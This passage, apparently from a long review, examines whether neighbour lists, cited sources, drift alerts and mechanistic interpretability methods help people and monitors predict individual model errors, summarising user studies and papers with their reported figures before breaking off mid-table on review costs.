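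High consistency means the example is a good guide to the model's output, much like the predictive gain Mayne and colleagues measured for written explanations. It doesn't show that the example influenced the model, since neighbours chosen from raw records could score well simply because the model treats similar patients alike.

Longer lists are harder to test. With thousands of training examples, almost every patient would have a different set of five neighbours, so there would be no second patient with the same explanation to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no finite sample is then enough to verify faithfulness. Two methods could give identical explanations for every case examined, even though one had a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. Grouping similar lists makes the measurement possible, but the result depends on how the lists are grouped.

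Consistency also depends on the population the model is used on. Dasgupta and colleagues split census records into two populations with different shares of high earners. The consistency of all four explanation methods they tested differed between the two populations, and the best method for one was not the best for the other. A hospital that has measured the faithfulness of its neighbour lists would have to measure it again if its patient population changed.

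## Do these outputs help people recognise a model's errors?

Even a list of neighbours that faithfully reflects a model may not help a doctor notice that the model is wrong. Whether it helps depends on how she uses the list, which we can learn only by testing people.

In the pneumonia case, the list might change how much she trusts the model, or how often she accepts its wrong ratings and rejects its right ones. It might also help her find the cause of a wrong rating, such as the faster treatment of past asthmatic patients. One of these outcomes can change without the others. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice, so a doctor can say she distrusts a model and still follow it.

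Researchers have studied some outputs and outcomes far more than others.

| What people see | Trust | Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones | Diagnosing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift scores and drift alerts | Interviews | No known experiment | Interviews and focus groups |
| Anomaly attributions | Experts' opinions | No known experiment | No known experiment |
| OOD warnings | Physicians' preferences | No known experiment | No known experiment |
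| Nearest training examples | Experiments | Experiments | No known experiment |
| Web sources for a language model's answer | Experiments | Experiments | No known experiment |
| Training sources for a language model's answer | No known experiment | No known experiment | No known experiment |

### Digits with their neighbours

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two online experiments with 349 people. Participants saw handwritten digits that a neural network had classified, and rated from 1 to 5 how correct each classification was. Some also saw the three nearest training images with their labels, while the others saw three unrelated digits.

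Errors looked slightly less wrong to people when they saw the neighbours. Misclassified digits got an average rating of 1.82 with neighbours and 1.62 without in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. These differences are about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings of correct classifications did not detectably change. In one example, the network had labelled a 6 as a 0, and the neighbours were 0s that looked like 6s, so the mistake seemed understandable. But the average ratings for errors stayed below 2, probably because people could read the digits for themselves.

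The neighbours had no detectable effect on trust in the network as a whole. Participants trusted the network less when 30% of the classifications they saw were wrong than when 3% were.

People recognise far fewer of a model's errors when they can't judge the answer themselves. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), 96 English speakers saw familiar digits and digits from Kannada, an Indian script, always with neighbours. They identified 77% of the network's errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. Yet they rated the neighbours slightly more helpful for misclassified Kannada digits (an average of 3.71 out of 5) than for misclassified familiar ones (3.49). People's ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them. Because everyone saw neighbours, the experiment can't show whether the neighbours made people better or worse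 at spotting errors.

### When neighbours change people's own answers

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested whether neighbours help people predict a classifier's behaviour. In the study, 149 people said whether each photograph was about baseball, and then guessed how the classifier would label it. After a first round without neighbours, one group saw each photograph with its four nearest neighbours and the other saw the photograph alone.

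In the last round of 20 photographs, the group with neighbours correctly predicted the classifier's answer for 14.3 on average, and the other group for 12.8. The classifier labelled 14 of the 20 photographs correctly, so someone who labelled them all correctly and assumed that the classifier would agree would have scored 14, only 0.3 below the average for the group with neighbours.

Seeing the neighbours also made people's own labels less accurate. Participants who saw them labelled 92% to 93% of the photographs correctly, compared with about 98% in the other group. For one photograph, the figures were 56% and 99%. The researchers had deliberately chosen many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The effect would still be a serious problem in a hospital, because a doctor needs to judge the patient independently to catch the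 model's mistakes.

### Examples from the predicted class and from its rivals

Birds are a harder test than digits or baseball, because few people know the species. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), 355 people saw photographs of birds with a classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Half of the labels were wrong. One group also saw up to five of the nearest training images, all from the predicted species. This group accepted 67% of the wrong labels, while a group that didn't see these images accepted 59%.

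The groups were judging different classifiers, so the neighbours may not account for the whole gap. A better-controlled comparison in the same study kept the classifier and neighbours the same and varied whether people saw boxes marking the parts of the birds that the classifier had matched. The boxes raised accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7% for birds, but made no reliable difference for photographs of everyday objects.

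In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 60 participants judge labels from the same system but varied the examples they saw. One group of 33 saw five examples from the predicted species, and the other 27 participants saw one example from each of the five most likely species.

| | Examples from the predicted species | Examples from the five likeliest species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 77.7% | 50.7% |
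| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

The paper also states that people in the 2022 study accepted 81.5% of wrong labels, but that figure covers right and wrong labels together.

The difference comes from how the tool selects its examples. Suppose the classifier mistakes an elegant tern for a Caspian tern. The tool searches its photographs of Caspian terns for the ones most like the new bird, and it will usually find a few that look very similar. It would also find a few if the bird really were a Caspian tern. In terms of probability,

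$$\frac{P(\text{close match}\mid\text{label right})}{P(\text{close match}\mid\text{label wrong})}\approx 1$$

and evidence with a ratio of 1 shouldn't change anyone's mind. People treat the match as support anyway, so they accept more wrong labels. If the screen also shows the closest elegant tern, they can compare the two species and see which fits better. That comparison is informative because it tends to favour the predicted species when the label is right and another species when it is wrong.

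This works only if the correct species is shown on the screen. For the bird photographs, it was nearly always among the classifier's ten most likely species. But if a bird's species were missing from the training data, all the candidates would be wrong, and a person could at most notice that none of them fits well.

Part of the improvement could be general suspicion, since people who saw rival species also rejected more correct labels. If they had only rejected extra labels at random, enough to lower their acceptance of correct ones from 91% to 80%, they would have rejected about 32% of the wrong ones. They actually rejected 49%, so they had also become better at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

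Whether showing rival species is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, but the system's real error rate was about 11%. If people behaved the same way at that rate, those shown rival species would catch about three more errors in every 100 photographs but reject about ten more right labels. Their overall accuracy would be 76%, compared with 83% for people who saw only the predicted species and 89% for someone who accepted every label. Showing rival species would then be worthwhile only if missing an error were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right label. However, people might behave differently when errors are rarer, and the experiment was small.

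Most evidence of this kind comes from non-experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that most studies recruited online crowd workers. An exception is *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), which tested clinicians on chest X-rays. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were right about 25% of the time, whether they used the retrieval method, saw a heat map, saw only the AI's answer or had no AI. The retrieval method therefore didn't help them reach the right answer, although the AI's errors didn't mislead them on average.

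### Sources beside a language model's answer

Newer experiments on language models had broadly similar results to the bird studies. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. The model's answer came with an explanation, links to web sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Participants' accuracy when the model was wrong | Participants' accuracy when the model was right |
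|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Both | 23.1% | 79.9% |

An explanation usually supports the model's answer whether or not the answer is right, much as neighbours from the predicted species do. When the model was wrong, people who saw only an explanation did worst. Their accuracy was 30.3% when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. Web pages can contradict the model, and 45 participants wrote that they gave a different answer from the model's when the sources contradicted it.

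Most participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may be because more careful people are more likely to click. The links were real and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for systems that cite irrelevant or invented pages.

Trust is an even less reliable guide than the accuracy figures. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the researchers had attached them at random. People reported less trust when they checked the citations. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared pairs of answers and did not always trust the better one more.

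People who trust a model less don't necessarily rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in a language model's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (by 0.44 standard deviations), but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

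Training sources might affect readers differently from web links. A reader can use an independent web page to check an answer. But if a model learned a false claim from a training document, showing that document would make the claim look better supported. Readers might not distinguish between checking an answer and explaining where it came from. One participant in a preliminary study for the 2025 experiment said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation", although the model may not have used the cited page to reach its answer.

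### Warnings and anomaly attributions

The available evidence on OOD warnings is mostly about what physicians want. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) showed four radiologists and four other physicians mock-ups of a pneumonia tool with alerts for unusual inputs, very high or low confidence, and unusual heat maps. The non-radiologists wanted all the alerts, while the radiologists wanted mainly the high-confidence ones. A follow-up with 33 radiologists measured accuracy but tested only the confidence alerts. It is still unknown whether a warning about an unusual X-ray helps a doctor reject a wrong reading.

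Evidence on anomaly attributions is similarly thin. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) used Shapley values to explain an autoencoder's alarms and reported positive feedback from domain experts. The building professionals also approved of Idé and Abe's attributions. Such feedback shouldn't count for much, given that the helpfulness ratings for Kannada digits were misleading. Siddiqui and colleagues tested only a simulated analyst.

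A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers already plant a fault in a single feature to see whether an attribution ranks that feature first. They could give the same records to engineers, show the attribution to half of the engineers, and compare how many in each group find the fault.

### What engineers do after a drift alert

Engineers ignore many drift alerts. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintain models in use. One estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Others had tried commercial monitoring services but found the statistics hard to interpret or act on. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier report on this research, adds that none of the engineers had found a way to set alerts that caught real problems without too many false alarms.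 They worried little about gradual drift, which regular retraining handled, and more about missing or corrupted data.

To diagnose a fault, the engineers typically split the data by customer group and looked for a pattern in the failures. They often restored the service first, by adding a rule or going back to an older model. One model kept failing to recognise the Egyptian president because people spell his name in many ways, so an engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. In another case, a colleague reading the code noticed that someone had swapped two variables. The engineer who described this believed that no test or monitor would have found the mistake.

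More recently, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) reported similar findings in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. The 37 practitioners in their seven focus groups could easily detect shifts but struggled to tell faults from harmless changes. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in a data source. Another used a diagram of how data moved through its system to find a filter that was discarding too many records. When the cause lay outside the system, such as a sales campaign, teams usually learned of it from business analysts.

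Some teams had better evidence than a single shift score. One treated a rise in missing values as important only if the model's predictions shifted at the same time, which cut false alarms. It also chose not to act on the predictions for some customers, so that it could see what happened without intervention. Researchers have developed methods that use causal graphs to trace shifts to their causes, but none of the participants used them in their live systems.

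*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week. Explanations of problems and their root causes made up only 7% of the improvements respondents chose for monitoring tools, compared with 19% for automatic set-up of monitors.

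These studies record what engineers say they do. None of them compares how often engineers find the right cause with and without a shift score. Drift also correlates only weakly with drops in accuracy, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

Retraining, a common response to drift, can make a model worse if nobody knows why the data changed. A practitioner in one of the focus groups described retraining a model on data that included temporary events. The model adapted to the new pattern, and its performance fell when the pattern disappeared.

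## Does knowing a model's internal mechanism predict its errors better?

Drift scores, anomaly scores and lists of neighbours compare a new case with past ones. Researchers with access to a network's internals can also work out how it gets its right answers, then check whether it reached a new answer in the same way. If it didn't, the answer may be more likely to be wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on inputs that differed from those they had used to study the model.

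### How researchers test a causal account

The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has about 8 billion parameters, so nobody can follow its calculations number by number. Researchers instead propose a short algorithm and test whether the network follows it on one task. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

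One of the tasks asks whether an item's price lies within a given range. The obvious algorithm makes two checks:

$$P=[\text{price}>\text{lower bound}],\qquad Q=[\text{price}<\text{upper bound}],\qquad \text{answer}=P\ \text{and}\ Q$$

The network might give right answers without computing either check. To find out, researchers run it on two prompts, called the base and the source, and copy the value of P from the source run into the base run.

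| Run | Question | P | Q | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Is $7 between $5 and $10? | True | True | Yes |
| Source | Is $6 between $8 and $12? | False | True | No |
| Base with the source's P | Is $7 between $5 and $10? | False | True | No |

If the copied activations store P, the network will now answer "no" to a question whose right answer is "yes". Copying Q instead should not change the answer, because Q is true in both runs. This second prediction matters because copying all the source's activations would also change the answer to "no", so a changed answer alone doesn't show where the network stores P.

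A network usually spreads a variable over many activations. A method called distributed alignment search therefore learns a few directions along which the variable seems to lie, and swaps only the part of the activations along those directions. If h stands for the activations at one point in the network and the columns of R are the learned directions, the swap is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+RR^\top\,(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})$$

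If there are only two activations and P lies along the first, swapping from a source with (−2, 5) into a base with (3, 1) gives (−2, 1). The search adjusts R until the network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that succeed is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

In Llama, the search worked best at the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for P and layers 11 and 12 for Q. Based on the swaps, the model may also have taken a shortcut when P was false, answering "no" without using Q.

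### Using the mechanism to predict errors

Huang and colleagues chose five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly identified. The model had to check price ranges, find the name that appeared only once in a sentence, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter. Each task had two shifted test sets, which changed details that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, one added typing errors and another added a fifth multiple-choice option that read "The correct answer is A". Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong outputs.

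The researchers compared four ways of predicting which outputs were right. One used the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words of its answer, and another used an ordinary probe trained on activations from right and wrong answers. The other two used the model's internal mechanism.

The first of these, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model's answer to a new prompt came from the variables in the algorithm. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a new price question. If it followed the algorithm, both P and Q must have been true. The method copies the new prompt's value of P into several verified prompts, which are prompts the model is known to have answered correctly. Where P was false and Q was true, the model's answer should change from "no" to "yes". Where P was true and Q was false, it should stay "no". The score is the share of the k verified prompts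 on which the model gives the predicted answer:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\bigl[\text{answer after swap }i=\text{answer the algorithm predicts}\bigr]$$

If 14 of 16 swaps succeed, the score is 0.875. The method then scores Q the same way. A low score suggests that the "yes" came from something other than the two checks. The calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt.

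The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier on the verified prompts to read a variable's value from the learned directions. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the most likely value. A probability of 0.98 for "P is true" means the activations clearly match one value, while 0.55 means they lie between the two. This method can miss unusual prompts, because a linear classifier becomes more certain the further an input lies from its boundary, even if no verified prompt was near that input.

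### What happened when the prompts changed

On unshifted prompts, knowing the mechanism gave no consistent advantage in predicting errors. For price ranges, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation and 0.80 for confidence. For multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.81 compared with 0.79).

On shifted prompts, counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 test sets, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. The table shows six of the sets. For confidence, it gives the best of four variants on each set, which slightly overstates that method's performance.

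| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, lira sign instead of dollar sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Name that appears once, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| City's country, misleading examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
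| Multiple choice, distracting fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Changing the currency sign from dollars to lira lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.63, even though the sign doesn't affect whether 7 lies between 5 and 10. The probe had presumably learned patterns that accompanied errors on dollar prompts but not on lira prompts. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. On longer Harry Potter passages, however, plain confidence predicted errors clearly better than either method based on the mechanism.

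Confidence can fail to predict errors when the examples in a prompt are misleading. Each prompt gave two cities in the same country as examples, then asked about a city in another country. With Vietnamese examples, the model was right 89% of the time, and its confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.74. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.93 in both cases.

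Another comparison changed only where the probe read its activations. When the researchers trained the probe at the location of the causal variable instead of the end of the prompt, its AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.81 on Chinese names and from 0.63 to 0.69 on the lira prompts. Knowing the variable's location therefore accounts for part of the advantage, and the swaps account for another part.

### What the method needs, and which rivals it faced

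Counterfactual simulation requires a proposed algorithm, which usually comes from researchers' knowledge of the task. A partial algorithm can be enough: the one for the multiple-choice questions described only how the model selects an option by its position, and included nothing about law or algebra. The method also needs verified examples, but these don't have to include wrong answers, which can be rare and expensive to collect. Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 training pairs from 1,024 correct answers.

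The method also takes a lot of computation. For price ranges, the researchers used the first 98 tokens of each answer. With 16 verified prompts, checking one variable would mean generating another 16 × 98 = 1,568 tokens for every answer. They didn't run the method on a model with 70 billion parameters because of the computation required.

The experiment also left out the statistics that monitoring tools use, such as drift scores and distances from the training data. It compared the method only with confidence scores and probes, so it can't show whether a causal account predicts errors better than an anomaly score on activations. Several studies from 2026 come closer to testing this, but none of them compares the two on a deployed model's ordinary errors.

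The closest study is *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which compares 48 image classifiers. For each class, the researchers extracted a circuit, the small part of the network that contributes most to recognising that class, and measured how similar the circuits were across different styles of image. A classifier's score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

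These scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the classifiers' accuracy on an unfamiliar style. Three common measures of similarity between activations reached 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. Banerjee and colleagues argue that such measures fail because two networks can have the same activations at one point but compute them differently. The correlations are good evidence for using circuits to choose between models, but the scores can't be used to identify which of a classifier's outputs are wrong.

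In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) address monitoring more directly. They measure how far an image model's circuit changes after deployment and use the result to predict the model's performance without labels. On average, their measure's correlation with actual performance was 34.1% better than that of existing substitutes for accuracy. This prediction also concerns a whole set of inputs, so a hospital could use it to judge how well the model performed on a month of X-rays, but not whether to trust its prediction for one patient.

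A narrower experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows that how far activations move can be a poor guide to their causal importance. The experiment altered the activations of a language model, Gemma 3, at two neighbouring positions in the text. The alterations moved the activations about equally far from their original values, so a distance score would have been about the same for both, but only one had a marked effect on the confidence the model stated.

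*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that detailed accounts of circuits often don't give useful warning of failures in deployment. It recommends measuring the whole network instead, much as doctors use a blood test without tracing every chemical reaction. The results from Banerjee and colleagues count against some measurements of this kind, but not all.

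### The same methods on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied Huang and colleagues' approach to a harder task. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged in one word whether each program was correct. The researchers tried to predict which verdicts were right. The causal variable was the verdict, which they located by swapping activations between programs.

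They tested each method under two kinds of shift. In the first, they trained it on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in another. In the second, they trained it on competition puzzles and tested it on practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, new language | Qwen3-Coder, new kind of task | gpt-oss, new kind of task |
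|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Value probing | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the methods based on the mechanism did better when the programming language changed. Value probing had a statistically significant average lead of 0.04 over confidence or the ordinary probe, whichever did better for each pair of languages. For gpt-oss, neither value probing nor counterfactual simulation did significantly better than those two methods. When the kind of task changed, all the methods did badly, and counterfactual simulation on Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse than guessing.

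Even the successes came mostly from recognising problems on which the model judged programs unreliably. When Campos and colleagues compared verdicts on programs written for the same problem, the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder under a change of language was only about 0.62. Recognising such problems helps a team decide which ones need more testing, but not which of ten candidate programs to keep.

A control experiment supports the causal approach. To test whether any six directions would be more robust than thousands of activations, the researchers replaced value probing's six learned directions with random ones. The AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was between 0.48 and 0.61 with the random directions, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 with the learned ones. Value probing also did as well as counterfactual simulation here, so a team that has found the right directions may not need the swaps, which take a lot of compute.

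### Tracing the steps of an answer

Whereas Huang and colleagues began with an algorithm that people had proposed, other researchers use software to map the computation. They train transcoders, small networks that imitate parts of a language model using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then build an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input words and possible outputs. Each link is an estimate of how much one node contributed to another.

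In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to check a model's reasoning one step at a time. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph for each step. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were linked, then trained a classifier on those numbers using steps labelled right or wrong.

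| Task | Best score based on outputs | Linear probe on activations | Attribution graphs | Right steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 37% |
| Maths word problems | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 80% |

The first three numeric columns are AUROCs, and the last gives the false alarms for attribution graphs. On arithmetic and word problems, the best of the other methods was the energy score, which is also a common OOD detector. This comparison comes closer than Huang and colleagues' to testing methods on individual outputs. The graphs did better than the energy score, but they used labelled errors, which the energy score doesn't use.

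The advantage didn't carry over well to other tasks. A classifier trained on graphs from arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.57 on word problems, below the energy score's 0.63. Training on all three tasks together raised it to 0.71.

One reason could be that the classifier learns correlations between errors and summaries of the graph, even though the links in the graph are meant to be causal. The summaries also include the probability and uncertainty of the output, so part of the classifier's information is the model's confidence in its output. When Zhao and colleagues removed the numbers that describe how the graph is connected, the AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.92 to 0.91.

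The causal evidence comes from a separate test, in which the model was working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It got 14 for the first sum, but then multiplied by 7 too early and got 98. The graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to get 21, then multiplied to get the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are explanations in Woodward's sense, although two repairs are too few to tell how often the approach works. Zhao and colleagues also consider that it takes too much computation for routine checking.

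Attribution graphs have also helped explain why language models make things up. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, some of its features lead it to say it can't answer. When a question contains a familiar name, other features suppress these, and the model answers. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact requested, it may invent one. The researchers confirmed this account by activating the "known name" features for an invented person, after which the model made up an answer about him.

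*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to individual lines of code written by a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The paper reports that in Python, Java and C++, features of the graphs predicted errors better than methods based on outputs or activations, and that changing selected features corrected some faulty code.

Some high scores in this field don't show that a method can predict unknown errors. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models so that a small circuit accounted for most of a behaviour. The circuit's preference for the right answer over a wrong one distinguished the original model's errors from its correct answers with a median AUROC of 0.89. But calculating that preference requires knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to flag unknown mistakes. The original model's own preference would have scored a perfect 1, because it defines what counts as an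 error, so the 0.89 shows that the circuit imitates the model well.

### The part of the computation that nobody has explained

Critics of mechanistic accounts point out that they leave much of a network's computation unexplained. Transcoders imitate the original network imperfectly, so attribution graphs include error nodes to represent the difference. He and colleagues measure their importance with the ratio

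$$\eta=\frac{\text{total strength of links from error nodes}}{\text{total strength of links from features}}$$

If the two totals are 30 and 60, η is 0.5, and a third of their combined influence comes from something the features don't describe. He and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign that the code may be wrong. It could also mean that the transcoders imitate the network poorly on that kind of code, in which case the ratio reflects the transcoders' limits more than the model's behavior.

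An account can also identify where an error came from but explain little about why it happened. In one maths problem from *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), the attribution graph traced a wrong answer mostly to the model's internal biases, especially the marker that opens every input, and hardly at all to the reasoning in the prompt. This suggests that the model didn't misread the reasoning, but it doesn't show why those biases favoured that answer.

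Mechanisms may also change with the inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) found circuits on ordinary photographs, searched for them again on shifted ones, and measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. Its method of leaving out unstable parts generally increased the overlap, but on one of the shifted sets the results varied widely between classes. A team that found a mechanism on last year's data would have to check that it still describes the model on this year's.

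Defenders can argue that a partial account of the mechanism is often enough. Huang and colleagues predicted errors on multiple-choice questions without knowing how the model reasoned about any subject. A change in the mechanism might also be a useful warning, as Peng and colleagues found for image models. This argument is weaker for a single answer, because the unexplained part of the mechanism may have caused the error.

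### Why sparse features have often disappointed

Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into components that people can often name. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that probes on these components had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on the original activations. They compared the two on a large collection of classification tasks, under conditions that included covariate shift, where a probe that uses a few meaningful components might be expected to do better because it could ignore accidental patterns.

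Johnston and colleagues got a similar result trying to detect prompts on which a model followed Bob's faulty rule. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a Mahalanobis distance calculated from Llama's sparse components had an AUROC of 0.49. The same distance on plain activations scored 0.53, so neither was of much use. Estimates of causal effects did much better in one case, reaching 0.83 with the local outlier factor for Mistral on the same questions, while plain activations scored 0.52.

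Simple statistics can predict errors well when they use the right few directions in a model's activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a subspace of two to eight dimensions, found with labelled examples, in which right and wrong statements form two groups. An answer's distance from the centre of each group predicted errors about as well as a trained probe did. Changing the activations in that subspace also changed how often a model made things up. But such internal measures predicted errors better than the uncertainty in the model's outputs only on questions designed around common misconceptions. On standard questions, the two did equally well.

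Sparse features may therefore be more useful for finding the cause of an error than for predicting one. A probe gives a probability that a step is wrong, while the multiplication feature gave Zhao and colleagues a specific hypothesis about the cause, which they could test by turning the feature off.

### When the mechanism works and the answer is wrong

Even a complete account of how a model reached its answer wouldn't establish whether the answer was true. In Claude, familiar names suppress the features for declining to answer before both correct and invented answers, so someone who saw only that suppression couldn't tell which would follow.

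Campos and colleagues measured a similar gap. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the learned directions between programs changed the verdict as intended 91% to 95% of the time, so those directions controlled the verdict. Yet value probing with the same directions predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than random directions. A variable that carries the verdict does so whether the verdict is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues also found some locations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes the variables there correctly even when it later goes wrong.

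A stable mechanism can still produce a wrong answer. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured how strongly they had to change a model's activations before its answer changed. They identified the word that the model's later layers most strongly represented just before it answered, then pushed the activations towards or away from that word in small steps. Answers that changed after a small push were more likely to be wrong, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75 across three models and five sets of questions.

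The method did poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, with AUROCs of about 0.58. On average, wrong answers there withstood pushes of 0.11 to 0.14 times the activations' size. In two of the three models, they withstood larger pushes than right answers to ordinary trivia questions did. The researchers tested for changed answers differently on the two sets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that answers based on misconceptions can be as hard to change as correct ones.

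The shifts that Huang and colleagues tested avoid this problem because they kept the correct algorithm the same, which concept shift would not do. If a shop starts adding 20% tax at the till, an item marked $9 will cost $10.80. A model that still compares $9 with the range from $5 to $10 will wrongly answer "yes", but both checks will have clear values and every swap will succeed, so counterfactual simulation would give the answer a high score.

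The pneumonia model has the same weakness. It would lower its risk estimate for a new asthmatic patient in the same way it did for past ones who survived, so a check for unusual processing would find nothing wrong. A doctor who could read the mechanism might object before any patient came to harm, but only because she already knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

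## Which evidence should decide whether an output is used?

A doctor deciding whether to act on a model's risk estimate needs to know, within minutes, the chance that this one estimate is wrong. The head of her department, who decides whether to keep using the model, needs its error rate over hundreds of patients and can usually wait for their outcomes.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI gets worse in use, similarly distinguishes soft failures from hard failures. In a soft failure, a changing patient population gradually lowers a model's accuracy. In a hard failure, a single anomalous record, such as an extreme laboratory result, leads to a confident wrong prediction. A model that is accurate enough to keep in service can still produce individual outputs that should be checked before anyone uses them.

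### When to send an output to review

Suppose someone can check an output before anyone acts on it. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, c the cost of acting on a wrong output, and r the cost of a review. Using the output unchecked has an expected cost of p × c. If a review always catches the error, reviewing costs r whether or not the output was wrong. Review is therefore cheaper when r is less than p × c, or

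$$p>\frac{r}{c}$$

In the earlier example of 10,000 records, the model was wrong about 20% of the 500 unusual records and 4% of the rest. Suppose a detector flags exactly the unusual ones, and each error costs 200.

| Cost of a review | Threshold r/c | Cheapest policy with the flag | Total cost with the flag | Total cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
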